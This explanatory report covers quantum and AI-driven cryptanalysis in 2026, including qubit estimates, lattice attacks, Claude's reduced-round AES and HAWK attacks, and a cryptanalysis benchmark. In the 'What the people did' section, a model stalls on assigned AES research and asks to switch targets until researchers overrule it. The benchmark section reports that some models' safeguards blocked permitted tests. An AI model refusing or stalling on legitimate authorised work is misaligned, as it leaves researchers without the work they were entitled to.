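The same method works on elliptic curves. On the small curve in the last section, with 19 elements and a public key Q equal to 12G, the sum aG + bQ doesn't change when a increases by 7 and b by 1, because 7G + Q is zero. Pollard's rho finds such a relation through a chance collision, while Shor's algorithm finds it from the pattern in all the sums together. The work Shor's algorithm requires depends mainly on the length of the numbers, so a quantum computer would break a 256-bit curve more easily than a 2,048-bit RSA key, although the curve is harder to break with published attacks on ordinary computers.

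### Grover's algorithm

Symmetric ciphers have no repeating pattern of this kind to exploit. The best general quantum attack on them is a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996.

A two-bit key has four possible values, each starting with an amplitude of 1/2. The machine tests them all together and changes the sign of the right one, making it −1/2. It then reflects every amplitude about the new average, 1/4, so a value that was 1/4 above the average ends up 1/4 below. The three wrong keys fall from 1/2 to 0 and the right key rises from −1/2 to 1, so a measurement is certain to find it. With more keys, each step raises the right key's amplitude only slightly, and the number of steps needed is about 0.79 times the square root of the number of keys.

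For AES-128 that comes to 1.4 × 10^19 steps, compared with 1.7 × 10^38 trials in an average brute-force search. If each step took a microsecond, the search would take about 460,000 years. A real machine would be much slower, because designs for quantum computers typically allow a microsecond for just one round of error correction, and each step of the search must run a full AES encryption and then undo it.

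Adding machines speeds up Grover's algorithm much less than it speeds up a brute-force search. A brute-force search stopped a tenth of the way through has a 10% chance of having found the key, but Grover's algorithm has only about a 2.4% chance at that point, because its chance of success is the square of an amplitude that grows steadily. A million quantum computers that divided the keys between them would finish only a thousand times faster than one, in 460 years. Finishing in one year would take about 210 billion of them. AES-256 would need 2^64 times as many steps as AES-128, so a longer key fully counters Grover's algorithm.

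### How large a machine the attacks need

Today's qubits make an error roughly once in a thousand operations, but factoring an RSA key takes billions of operations. Designers therefore spread each reliable, or logical, qubit over many physical ones and constantly check them for errors. In the usual scheme, the surface code, one logical qubit requires hundreds of physical qubits.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered the requirement to fewer than a million qubits, with a longer running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware: a square grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, a microsecond for each round of error correction, and ten microseconds for the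 control system to react. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that the 2025 estimate also assumes a grid with no defective qubits.

Much of the reduction came from a new way of doing the arithmetic. Researchers had generally assumed that calculating with remainders modulo a 2,048-bit number took at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed how to split the calculation into pieces modulo small primes and keep only an approximation of the result. Their method needed few qubits but about two trillion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it takes substantial resources on error-corrected machines. Gidney cut the number of gates by a factor of more than a hundred and stored idle qubits more compactly.

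A Google team's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve would take half a million physical qubits on a similar grid. The lower estimates from 2026 assume different hardware, so they aren't simply improvements on Gidney's.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a quantum computer made of single atoms that beams of light hold in place and move around. Because the light can bring any atom next to any other, the computer can use denser error-correcting codes, one of which fits 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 physical ones. But it would be slow, since Cain, Xu and colleagues assume that each round of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than Gidney assumes. Their fastest design for breaking a 256-bit curve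 uses about 26,000 atoms and would take ten days. A machine with only 10,000 atoms would take roughly a hundred times as long, or about three years.

Pappalardo and colleagues use "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that can make one of the two main types of error extremely rare. A design that has to correct only the other type needs far fewer physical qubits. They get their lowest figures by assuming that each qubit accidentally flips between 0 and 1 about once a century, a far longer interval than any yet measured. If the flips happened once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits instead of 23,000.

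| Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | square grid | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 |
| RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | square grid | Gidney |
| RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms | Cain and colleagues |
| RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | cat qubits | Pappalardo and colleagues |
| 256-bit curve | 500,000 | tens of minutes | square grid | *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* |
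| 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | movable atoms | Cain and colleagues |
| 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 1 hour | cat qubits | Pappalardo and colleagues |

IonQ, which builds quantum computers from trapped ions, gives a similar estimate of 20,000 qubits and under 26 days for a 256-bit curve. The other low estimates also come mostly from employees of companies developing the hardware they describe, Oratomic for the atoms and Alice & Bob for the cat qubits. That is a reason to be careful with their assumptions, though the calculations are detailed enough for others to check.

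The Google team is sceptical of the smallest designs. One of these, Pinnacle, would break 2,048-bit RSA in nearly a month with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits, but each qubit would have to connect to ten others. The team thinks a grid of half a million qubits with simpler connections is better understood and probably easier to build.

Any of these machines would be far larger than those that exist. Cain and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the most advanced quantum processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Experiments had run error-corrected computations on up to 500 atoms, and had trapped 6,100 without computing with them. A 26,000-atom machine would need about 50 times as many working qubits as the 500-atom experiment, and would also have to run several times faster for ten days. Building one would be a big engineering project, but it looks much less remote than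 a machine with 20 million qubits did in 2019.

### AI's part in lowering the estimates

AI deserves little of the credit for the largest reductions. Gidney's reduction came from techniques that people had published in 2023 and 2024. Pappalardo and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to review their text and code, rewrite some sections and make some figures.

AI has done more on the logical circuits, the lists of operations that a quantum computer has to perform. Antipov (2026), in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, reports that Claude Mythos spent 53 hours on a problem researchers had worked on for years, and credits it with reducing the computation needed for an attack 17-fold. The new approach saved only 19 of the thousand or so qubits that an attack on a 256-bit curve needs. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes another project, in which AI agents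 wrote a version of Shor's attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256 that the proof checker Lean can verify. This makes the estimates of what an attack requires more trustworthy but doesn't lower them.

The circuits improved quickly in 2026. In March, the Google team's circuit for breaking a 256-bit curve needed about 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. By July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) had reduced the qubits to 835. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), published in November, cites circuits with as few as 24.9 million gates, though these use more qubits. This work suits AI agents because a program can check whether a new circuit is correct and count its gates. Better circuits alone can't break the encryption, because someone still has to build thousands of good qubits and keep them working together for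 hours or days.

### Learning with errors

Post-quantum methods for key exchange and signatures must be based on mathematical problems without a pattern that Shor's algorithm can find. In 2024, NIST published its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on versions of learning with errors, a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005.

Suppose that x and y are secret whole numbers from 0 to 22, and that someone publishes these three equations:

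3x + 7y = 3

11x + 4y = 17

6x + 13y = 20

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, and each number on the right may be 1 too high or 1 too low. Treating the first two equations as exact gives x = 2 and y = 16, but then the left side of the third equation comes to 13, which is more than 1 away from 20. The secret is x = 5 and y = 8, which gives 2, 18 and 19, all within 1 of the published numbers. No other pair of values fits all three equations.

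School algebra would quickly solve the equations if they contained no errors, however many unknowns there were. But each step of the algebra multiplies and combines the errors until they obscure the answer.

The equations can serve as a public key. To send one secret bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them, such as the first and third, which gives 9x + 20y = 0 (since 3 + 20 is 23, which leaves a remainder of 0). The sender leaves the right side alone to send a 0, or adds 11, about half of 23, to send a 1. Suppose the sender transmits 9, 20 and 11. The owner of the secret works out that 9 × 5 + 20 × 8 leaves a remainder of 21, and subtracts this from 11 to get −10, which becomes 13 when 23 is added. That is much closer to 11 than to 0 or 23, so the owner can tell the bit was a 1 despite the small errors in the equations.

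ML-KEM works on the same principle, with 512, 768 or 1,024 unknowns, depending on the version, and remainders after division by 3,329. To save space and time, ML-KEM doesn't choose all the numbers multiplying the unknowns independently. They come in blocks of 256 rows, and within a block each row after the first is the previous one shifted by one place, with the number that drops off the end returning at the start with its sign changed. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice. An ML-KEM-768 public key takes up 1,184 bytes, while FrodoKEM-976, a scheme of comparable strength without this structure, needs 15,632.

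### Attacking lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. In the small example, each choice of x and y gives three exact left-hand sides, which are the coordinates of a point. Adding multiples of 23 to the coordinates extends these points into an endless grid. The published numbers (3, 17, 20) lie close to the grid point (2, 18, 19), and anyone who finds that point can work out the secret.

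How hard it is to find the nearest point depends on how the lattice is described. A few arrows can describe the whole lattice, because every point can be reached by following them forwards or backwards a whole number of times. The nearest point is easy to find if the arrows are short and at wide angles to each other, and hard to find if they are long and point in similar directions. Lattice reduction takes a set of long arrows that point in similar directions and finds shorter ones, at wider angles, that describe the same lattice.

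In two dimensions this takes only a few steps. With the arrows (23, 0) and (9, 1), subtracting the second twice from the first gives (5, −2). Subtracting that twice from (9, 1) gives (−1, 5), and adding the two new arrows gives (4, 3). The arrows (4, 3) and (−1, 5) describe the same lattice as the original pair, but each is only about 5 units long.

With hundreds of dimensions, simple subtraction stops shortening the arrows while they are still much too long. Attackers then take a block of arrows, search for the shortest combination, put it back into the set and move on to the next block. Larger blocks produce shorter arrows, but each extra arrow in a block increases the computation needed for the search by about a fifth. Attacking ML-KEM-512 takes blocks of about 400 arrows.

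In 2021 the designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, estimated how many basic logic operations such attacks would take on an ordinary computer. NIST had asked for each size of the scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES with a particular key length.

| Version | Estimated cost of attack | Comparison | Cost of brute force, by NIST's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2^151 | AES-128 | 2^143 |
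| ML-KEM-768 | 2^215 | AES-192 | 2^207 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 2^287 | AES-256 | 2^272 |

(The AES figures are higher than the key lengths because testing one key takes thousands of logic operations.) At 10^21 operations a second, the attack on ML-KEM-512 would take about 10^17 years. It would also need far more memory than all the digital storage in the world. The designers acknowledged the uncertainty and gave a range of roughly 2^135 to 2^165 for the smallest size, but even the bottom of that range is a trillion times the reference budget.

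These attacks treat ML-KEM's lattice as if it were random. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the designers as saying that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". Critics had worried for years that someone would find a way to exploit that structure.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, and one showed a way to do so on a quantum computer. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the results came from unreleased Claude models and that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November.

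The title of the main paper leaked a few hours early. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Another user recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones until one matched the hash. Even a good hash, such as SHA-256, does not protect a message that an attacker can guess.

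A newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the papers on the day they came out. Its members include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green, and it is independent of Anthropic, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as about

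n^(poly(k) log n),

where n is the size of each structured block, k is related to the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays the same and n grows, this is much slower growth than the exponential growth that cryptographers had expected.

ML-KEM grows differently. All three versions have n = 256, and the larger ones raise k from 2 to 3 or 4, which increases the attack's exponent. The attack is useless at these sizes, since CIRG calls the computation it requires "galactic" and says that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. The older attacks need far fewer operations, but nobody can carry those out either. By comparison, Shor's algorithm needs only about 2^33 Toffoli gates to factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in the design by Pappalardo and colleagues.

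Cryptographers are still concerned because the exponent in the formula might be reduced. If it were the base-2 logarithm of n, which is 8 when n is 256, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations. The real attack takes more than 2^1000, so its exponent must be more than 15 times larger. Nobody knows how much of that factor is necessary, and Aaronson notes that researchers often improve such constants. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future and says the key question is whether they will make the actual standards easier to break.

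Before the paper appeared, Aaronson wrote that we could no longer assume these structured problems are hard for quantum computers. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson stresses that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of k. Whether anyone can remove that dependence may decide how much the discovery matters for real encryption.

The other three papers support the security of lattice schemes, especially those without the extra structure. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence for unstructured schemes. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, but it is worth more when the same models succeeded in finding a new attack on the structured version. (CIRG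 mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. These use the disproof of a conjecture about logic problems and are separate from Anthropic's work.)

A similar alarm arose in April 2024, when Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum attack on lattices, which Schneier discusses in the essay *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*. Other researchers found an error in the attack within about a week. Anthropic's results are unlikely to fail in this way, because the company released proofs that Lean had checked, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

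Anthropic said the attack had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices but still described ML-KEM and ML-DSA as among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Aaronson had asked years earlier why NIST didn't simply accept larger keys and avoid the structure, and he never got a fully satisfying answer. The usual answer is efficiency. For a web page, the extra data for a FrodoKEM key, about 14 kilobytes, would be an annoyance but not a disaster. It would be harder to accommodate on small devices and low-capacity radio links.

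The advice for people already using the standards hardly changed. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) recommends doing nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys or algorithms is more likely to cause a security failure than the new attack. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and choosing the highest security level that each application can support. It also wants NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen one such backup for key exchange, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

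### Recording traffic to decrypt later

The main reason to replace key exchange before a quantum computer can break it is that an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. Cloudflare calls this a "harvest-now-decrypt-later" attack. If a hospital sends records in 2026 that must stay secret until 2046, a quantum computer built before then could expose them. Changing the encryption after the records are sent won't protect copies already recorded.

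An early quantum computer couldn't decrypt everything in such an archive, because each modern web session would need its own run of Shor's algorithm. At about an hour a run, the machine that Pappalardo and colleagues describe could decrypt around 8,500 sessions a year. Its owners would probably choose diplomatic or military traffic over ordinary browsing. They could decrypt far more sessions per run from old recordings in which one RSA key protected many sessions.

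Companies replaced key exchange first because forging signatures doesn't expose previously recorded traffic. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* describes how authentication became the main concern in 2026 as estimates of the hardware needed for an attack fell.

### Using two schemes together

Most connections that use ML-KEM combine it with Curve25519 in a hybrid. The browser and server perform both key exchanges and mix the two resulting secrets into one key. Bernstein has argued strongly against dropping the curve, which adds little overhead and protects users if ML-KEM or its software implementation turns out to have a flaw.

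A hybrid like this gives less protection against a quantum computer than it seems to, because Shor's algorithm breaks the elliptic-curve part and leaves only ML-KEM. The undisclosed attack on elliptic curves that AI models found in 2026 could have a similar effect using ordinary computers, at least for an attacker able to pay for it. In either case, the hybrid is still as strong as ML-KEM. Protecting against a future quantum attack on ML-KEM would require a second post-quantum scheme, such as HQC. CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations would allow this, though it would slow connections.

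### How far the migration has gone

The move to quantum-resistant key exchange is well advanced. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, according to Martin. Ryan lists Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH among the software that supports it or includes it in its protocols. The figure covers only browsers connecting to one large network. Most of those browsers update automatically, and equipment that nobody updates will take much longer to change.

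Post-quantum signatures are far behind, partly because they are bigger. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the usual elliptic-curve signature, and opening a web page involves checking several. In 2026, Cloudflare described its own use of post-quantum signatures as limited to early pilots. It said standards for web certificates were close, but work on many other protocols was only starting.

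Deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant encryption are moving closer. Google had set a target of 2029. On 3 December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the NSA in urging a fast switch. NIST had planned to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves by 2030, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026), and has since said it will bring its dates forward.

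## How AI has been used to find new attacks

Researchers can use AI to turn computing power into attacks in two ways. They can train a neural network on the output of one cipher until it learns a pattern that helps reveal the key. Or they can give a general-purpose model the published literature and a computer, and ask it to look for an attack as a human cryptanalyst would. The specialised networks came first, but the important results of 2026 came from general-purpose models.

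### Neural networks trained on Speck

Speck is a family of small, fast ciphers that the NSA published in 2013. The smallest version encrypts 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. In 2019 Aron Gohr, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, trained neural networks to attack versions of it with fewer rounds.

Gohr started from differential cryptanalysis, a standard technique in which the attacker gets the victim to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the outputs differ. With a perfect cipher, the outputs would look unrelated. Gohr trained each network on 10 million pairs of outputs. In about half the pairs, the original messages differed in one particular bit, and in the rest they were unrelated. The network had to tell which kind each pair was. For comparison, Gohr calculated how well an attacker could do with a complete table of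 how often each difference between outputs occurs.

| Rounds of Speck | Network's accuracy | Accuracy using the table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

By eight rounds, the network does only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. But a small advantage is enough to search for a key. The attacker guesses the key material for the last round, undoes that round on both outputs and runs the network on the results. A correct guess tends to produce pairs that the network scores as related, while a wrong guess tends to produce noise. Gohr used this method to cut the work of attacking 11 rounds to about 2^38 encryptions, from 2^46 for the best earlier attack.

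The networks beat a complete table of differences, so they must have been using something else. In 2021 Adrien Benamira and colleagues found that the networks were also using what the data probably looked like one and two rounds earlier. With this knowledge, the researchers could write a program without a neural network that was about as accurate.

Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended the neural approach to 13 rounds in 2022. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists a conventional attack as the best known on this version of Speck. It covers 14 of the 22 rounds and takes 2^60.58 operations, only about 11 times fewer than trying every key.

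### SALSA and learning with errors

A second group of researchers used neural networks to attack learning with errors, the problem ML-KEM is based on. In 2022 Emily Wenger, Mingjie Chen, François Charton and Kristin Lauter published SALSA, which uses a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots.

The attacker collects many equations with the same secret, such as 3x + 7y = 3 from the earlier example, where the number on the right may be slightly wrong. The transformer is given the multipliers, 3 and 7, and learns to predict the number on the right. If its predictions become more accurate than chance, it must have picked up some information about the secret. The attacker extracts that information with made-up equations. Suppose each unknown is either 0 or 1. Given the multipliers 11 and 0, a well-trained network will output a number near 0 if x is 0 and near 11 if x is 1.

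SALSA solved problems with up to 128 unknowns, but in the largest, only three unknowns were 1 and the rest were 0. Those three 1s can be placed in only 341,376 ways, and an ordinary computer can check them all in a fraction of a second. SALSA also needed millions of equations, far more than an eavesdropper would normally get.

Later versions did much better. In 2023 the group used about 1,400 equations to recover secrets with 350 unknowns, 60 of them equal to 1. In 2024 it recovered secrets with 1,024 unknowns, again with few equal to 1. Much of the improvement came from applying lattice reduction to the equations before training, so the network was by then performing only part of the attack.

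The group has also tried problems as large as the smallest version of ML-KEM, which has 512 unknowns. It recovered secrets in 28 to 36 hours when only 9 to 11 of the unknowns were not zero. In a real ML-KEM-512 key, about 350 are not zero. One conventional attack found none of these simplified secrets in more than 1,100 hours, but in 2025 Alexander Karenin, Elena Kirshanova and colleagues used a different conventional attack to solve problems from the same set several times faster than the neural method. SALSA has therefore shown that a transformer can learn something about these secrets, but not that it is the best way to find them. It has not changed the recommended sizes for ML-KEM.

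### Seven rounds of AES

In July 2026, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic published an improved attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven, using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. This was the first notable attack on a much-studied cipher produced by a general-purpose model.

The attack improves on one from 2013, in which the attacker calculates forwards from the message and backwards from the encrypted block, and looks for a match in a huge table that describes the four rounds in the middle. To reach those rounds, the attacker has to guess some bytes of the key. The old attack prepared a new table lookup for each of the 256 possible values of one of these bytes.

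Claude found a way to look in the attack's table without guessing the unknown byte s. The method relies on how AES replaces each byte, using a fixed lookup table built by taking reciprocals in a special arithmetic with 256 numbers. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains that the two halves of the attack work with the same collection of values in different forms. Once reciprocals are taken on one side, the only effect of s is to multiply every value by s² and add s.

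Something similar is possible with ordinary numbers. Multiplying 1, 3 and 7 by 5 and adding 2 gives 7, 17 and 37. The numbers change, but in both lists the second gap is twice the first. Someone who knew only that ratio could match the lists without knowing about the 5 or the 2. Claude devised a fingerprint with the same property for the collections of bytes and called it the Möbius Bridge.

The fingerprint takes longer to compute than the old lookup, which offsets some of the gain from removing 256 guesses. Other optimisations made up for this, and the final attack is between 200 and 800 times faster, depending on how one counts. The work falls from 2^99 AES encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4. At 10^21 encryptions a second, the attack would take between 9 and 38 days instead of 20 years.

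The attack is impractical because the victim must encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks under one key, which would take nearly 1,300 years at 10^21 blocks a second. An attack that Patrick Derbez described in 2016 takes 2^99 work but needs only 2^97 blocks, according to Fluri and colleagues. If the victim's encryptions count as work, the older attack takes less in total.

Nobody can run the whole attack on seven-round AES, so Nasr and Carlini ran it from start to finish on a toy version of AES with a 24-bit key. They also tested parts of it on the seven-round cipher and recovered all 50 keys they tried, but they gave the program the matching table entry and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to search for.

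### What the people did

Anthropic describes the discovery as almost entirely autonomous. The model came up with the bridge, the optimisations and the arguments for their correctness, at a cost of roughly $100,000 in usage fees. But people chose the problem and had to keep the model from stopping work on it.

In the first runs, Claude concluded that AES was too well studied to attack and that the researchers should choose another target. One researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and Claude rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researchers sent it only three substantive messages, none of which contained any cryptography. In one they refused its request to switch to a different cipher, and in another they wrote "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The idea for the bridge came at the end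 of those three days and took a few more days to refine.

Checking the attack took far longer. Two researchers spent nearly a month on it, several hundred hours in all, before they were satisfied that it was correct. They weren't cryptography specialists and had to learn a good deal of the subject as they went.

### HAWK and less-studied ciphers

On the same day, Anthropic published a more damaging attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates NIST advanced in May to the third round of a competition, according to The Hacker News (2026). Forging HAWK signatures requires finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker work with about half as many dimensions. They didn't have a suitable symmetry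 for HAWK, but Claude found one.

The search took about 60 hours and again cost about $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but not in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work and persuaded the first.

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers had published as a target for attackers. The attack cut the number of operations needed to break it from 2^64 to 2^38, and runs in a few hours. The versions meant for real use are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. Matthew Green, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer, thinks this very probably ends HAWK's chance of becoming a standard, because its main attraction was efficiency. In *Some notes about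 Anthropic’s new results* (2026), he finds it especially concerning that the attack needed no new mathematics. It only required applying well-known tools more thoroughly, which AI models do well.

Some of Claude's largest improvements were on ciphers that have had much less attention than AES.

| Target | Best attack before | Attack found with Claude | Run in full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 work | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 work | no |
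| HAWK-256 | 2^64 work | 2^38 work | yes |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 work | under an hour on a desktop computer | yes |

The earlier attack on LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, also needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while Claude's needs fewer than 2^30 messages. Claude also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, which lost the competition that selected AES. Its gains on SHA-1, the stream cipher Salsa20 and the Poseidon hash function were less than tenfold. The full versions of LEA, Serpent and AES remain unbroken.

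### Testing models on 191 ciphers and schemes

*CryptanalysisBench*, which researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions released in July 2026, gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds than individual successes do. It contains 191 ciphers, hash functions, signature schemes and other designs, most of them losing entries in NIST competitions. The model reads a design's source code and writes a program to attack it. A separate computer holds the secret keys and runs the program against new ones, so the model can't pass by writing a convincing argument.

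People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the designs. Given two hours per design, five models each broke between 32 and 42 of them, with Claude Mythos 5 breaking the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke only nine. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 couldn't be evaluated because their safeguards blocked the tests.

The other 142 designs, including AES, had no known attack practical enough to put them in the first group. Together, the models broke 14 of these at full strength. Fluri and colleagues found that only two of the 14 had a real flaw in the design. Ten had bugs in the sample code, and two had ambiguous specifications that allowed insecure versions. Most successes against weakened versions used textbook methods that wouldn't work against the full design.

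The clearest new discovery was an attack on SpoC, a cipher for small devices. Its 128-bit version skips an initial scrambling step if the message and the accompanying data are both empty. An attacker can encrypt an empty message and a one-block message, combine the results to learn the cipher's entire internal state, then run the cipher backwards to get the key. Two models found this attack independently. The design mistake is simple, but apparently nobody had reported it.

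Models may also succeed by remembering published attacks. To test this, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. A paper had broken its core in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attacker sees the results of a calculation that uses one secret and many different public numbers. The May paper's best method finds the secret with only 11 public numbers. No model rediscovered that method, but two succeeded with 25 numbers, using a simpler trick that the paper didn't contain. On this evidence, models in the summer of 2026 could work out new attacks of moderate difficulty but not the best ones. Much stronger models have appeared since.

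### How the seeds of P-256 were made

In October 2026 Claude solved a historical puzzle about the elliptic curve P-256. Its designers at the NSA derived the curve's equation from the SHA-1 hash of a 20-byte number called a seed. This was supposed to show that they hadn't picked the curve for a hidden weakness. But they never explained how they chose the seed, so people could suspect that they had tried many seeds until one gave a curve they knew how to break.

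The usual story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke and then forgotten the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty to anyone who could find the sentence. Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the story, and that Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes.

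The seeds came from drand48, a common random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock, and not from a sentence. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) dates the P-256 seed to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. It was the 1,842nd seed the program tried after the generator started.

This took very little processing power. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and trying 2,000 seeds for each gives about 2^37 candidates, which an ordinary computer can generate in hours. Earlier attempts had failed because people were searching for English sentences. It may have helped that the person asking hadn't told Claude about those attempts.

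The answer makes deliberate sabotage much less plausible. Bernstein and Lange had described a way for the NSA to hide a weakness if it could choose among about 2^70 seeds. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had been able to pick any second in those two years, it would have had barely 2^30 seeds to choose from. But knowing where a curve came from doesn't make it harder to break. In October, Valsorda was recommending the NIST curves over Curve25519, about seven weeks before the NSA's warning made him doubt all 256-bit curves.

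### Ciphers from the archives

That autumn, people also used AI models to read dozens of old coded documents. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry reproduction of an 1809 letter to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs normally done by different specialists. In September the same model decoded a German radio message from the First World War and matched it to naval records from 1918, according to Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026).

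These feats have little bearing on whether AI could break modern encryption. Ciphers worked by hand leave traces of the underlying language. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 2^88 possible keys, too many for an ordinary computer to try. Yet puzzle-solvers break such ciphers with a pencil, because whatever symbol replaces E is still the most common. AES, a modern cipher, removes those traces, so a model's knowledge of French, military history and handwriting helps it with Napoleon's letters but not with an encrypted web page.

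Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved old ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026)). Many had probably survived because few people had the time and skills to work on them. Obscure modern ciphers may have survived for the same reason.

### What more computation buys

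Nobody can calculate the odds that an attacker who uses a bigger computer for research will find a new attack, although anyone can calculate what the same computer would achieve by brute force.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is one of the largest research runs with published figures. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and mathematicians had been stuck on it for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the effort at 10,000 agents and 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent, in less than four days. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof that a computer can check. (How much of the idea came from the agents is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI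 took up the method after hearing of unpublished work of his, which the company denies having seen.)

The $100,000 that Anthropic spent on the AES attack would rent one H100 chip for a little over three years at the prices Eric Lu paid to factor RSA-260. The about 505,000 chips that match the reference budget could therefore support roughly 150,000 projects of that size in a year. This estimate is crude because it treats usage fees as chip rental, but it suggests that an AI developer could search every published cipher for weaknesses many times over.

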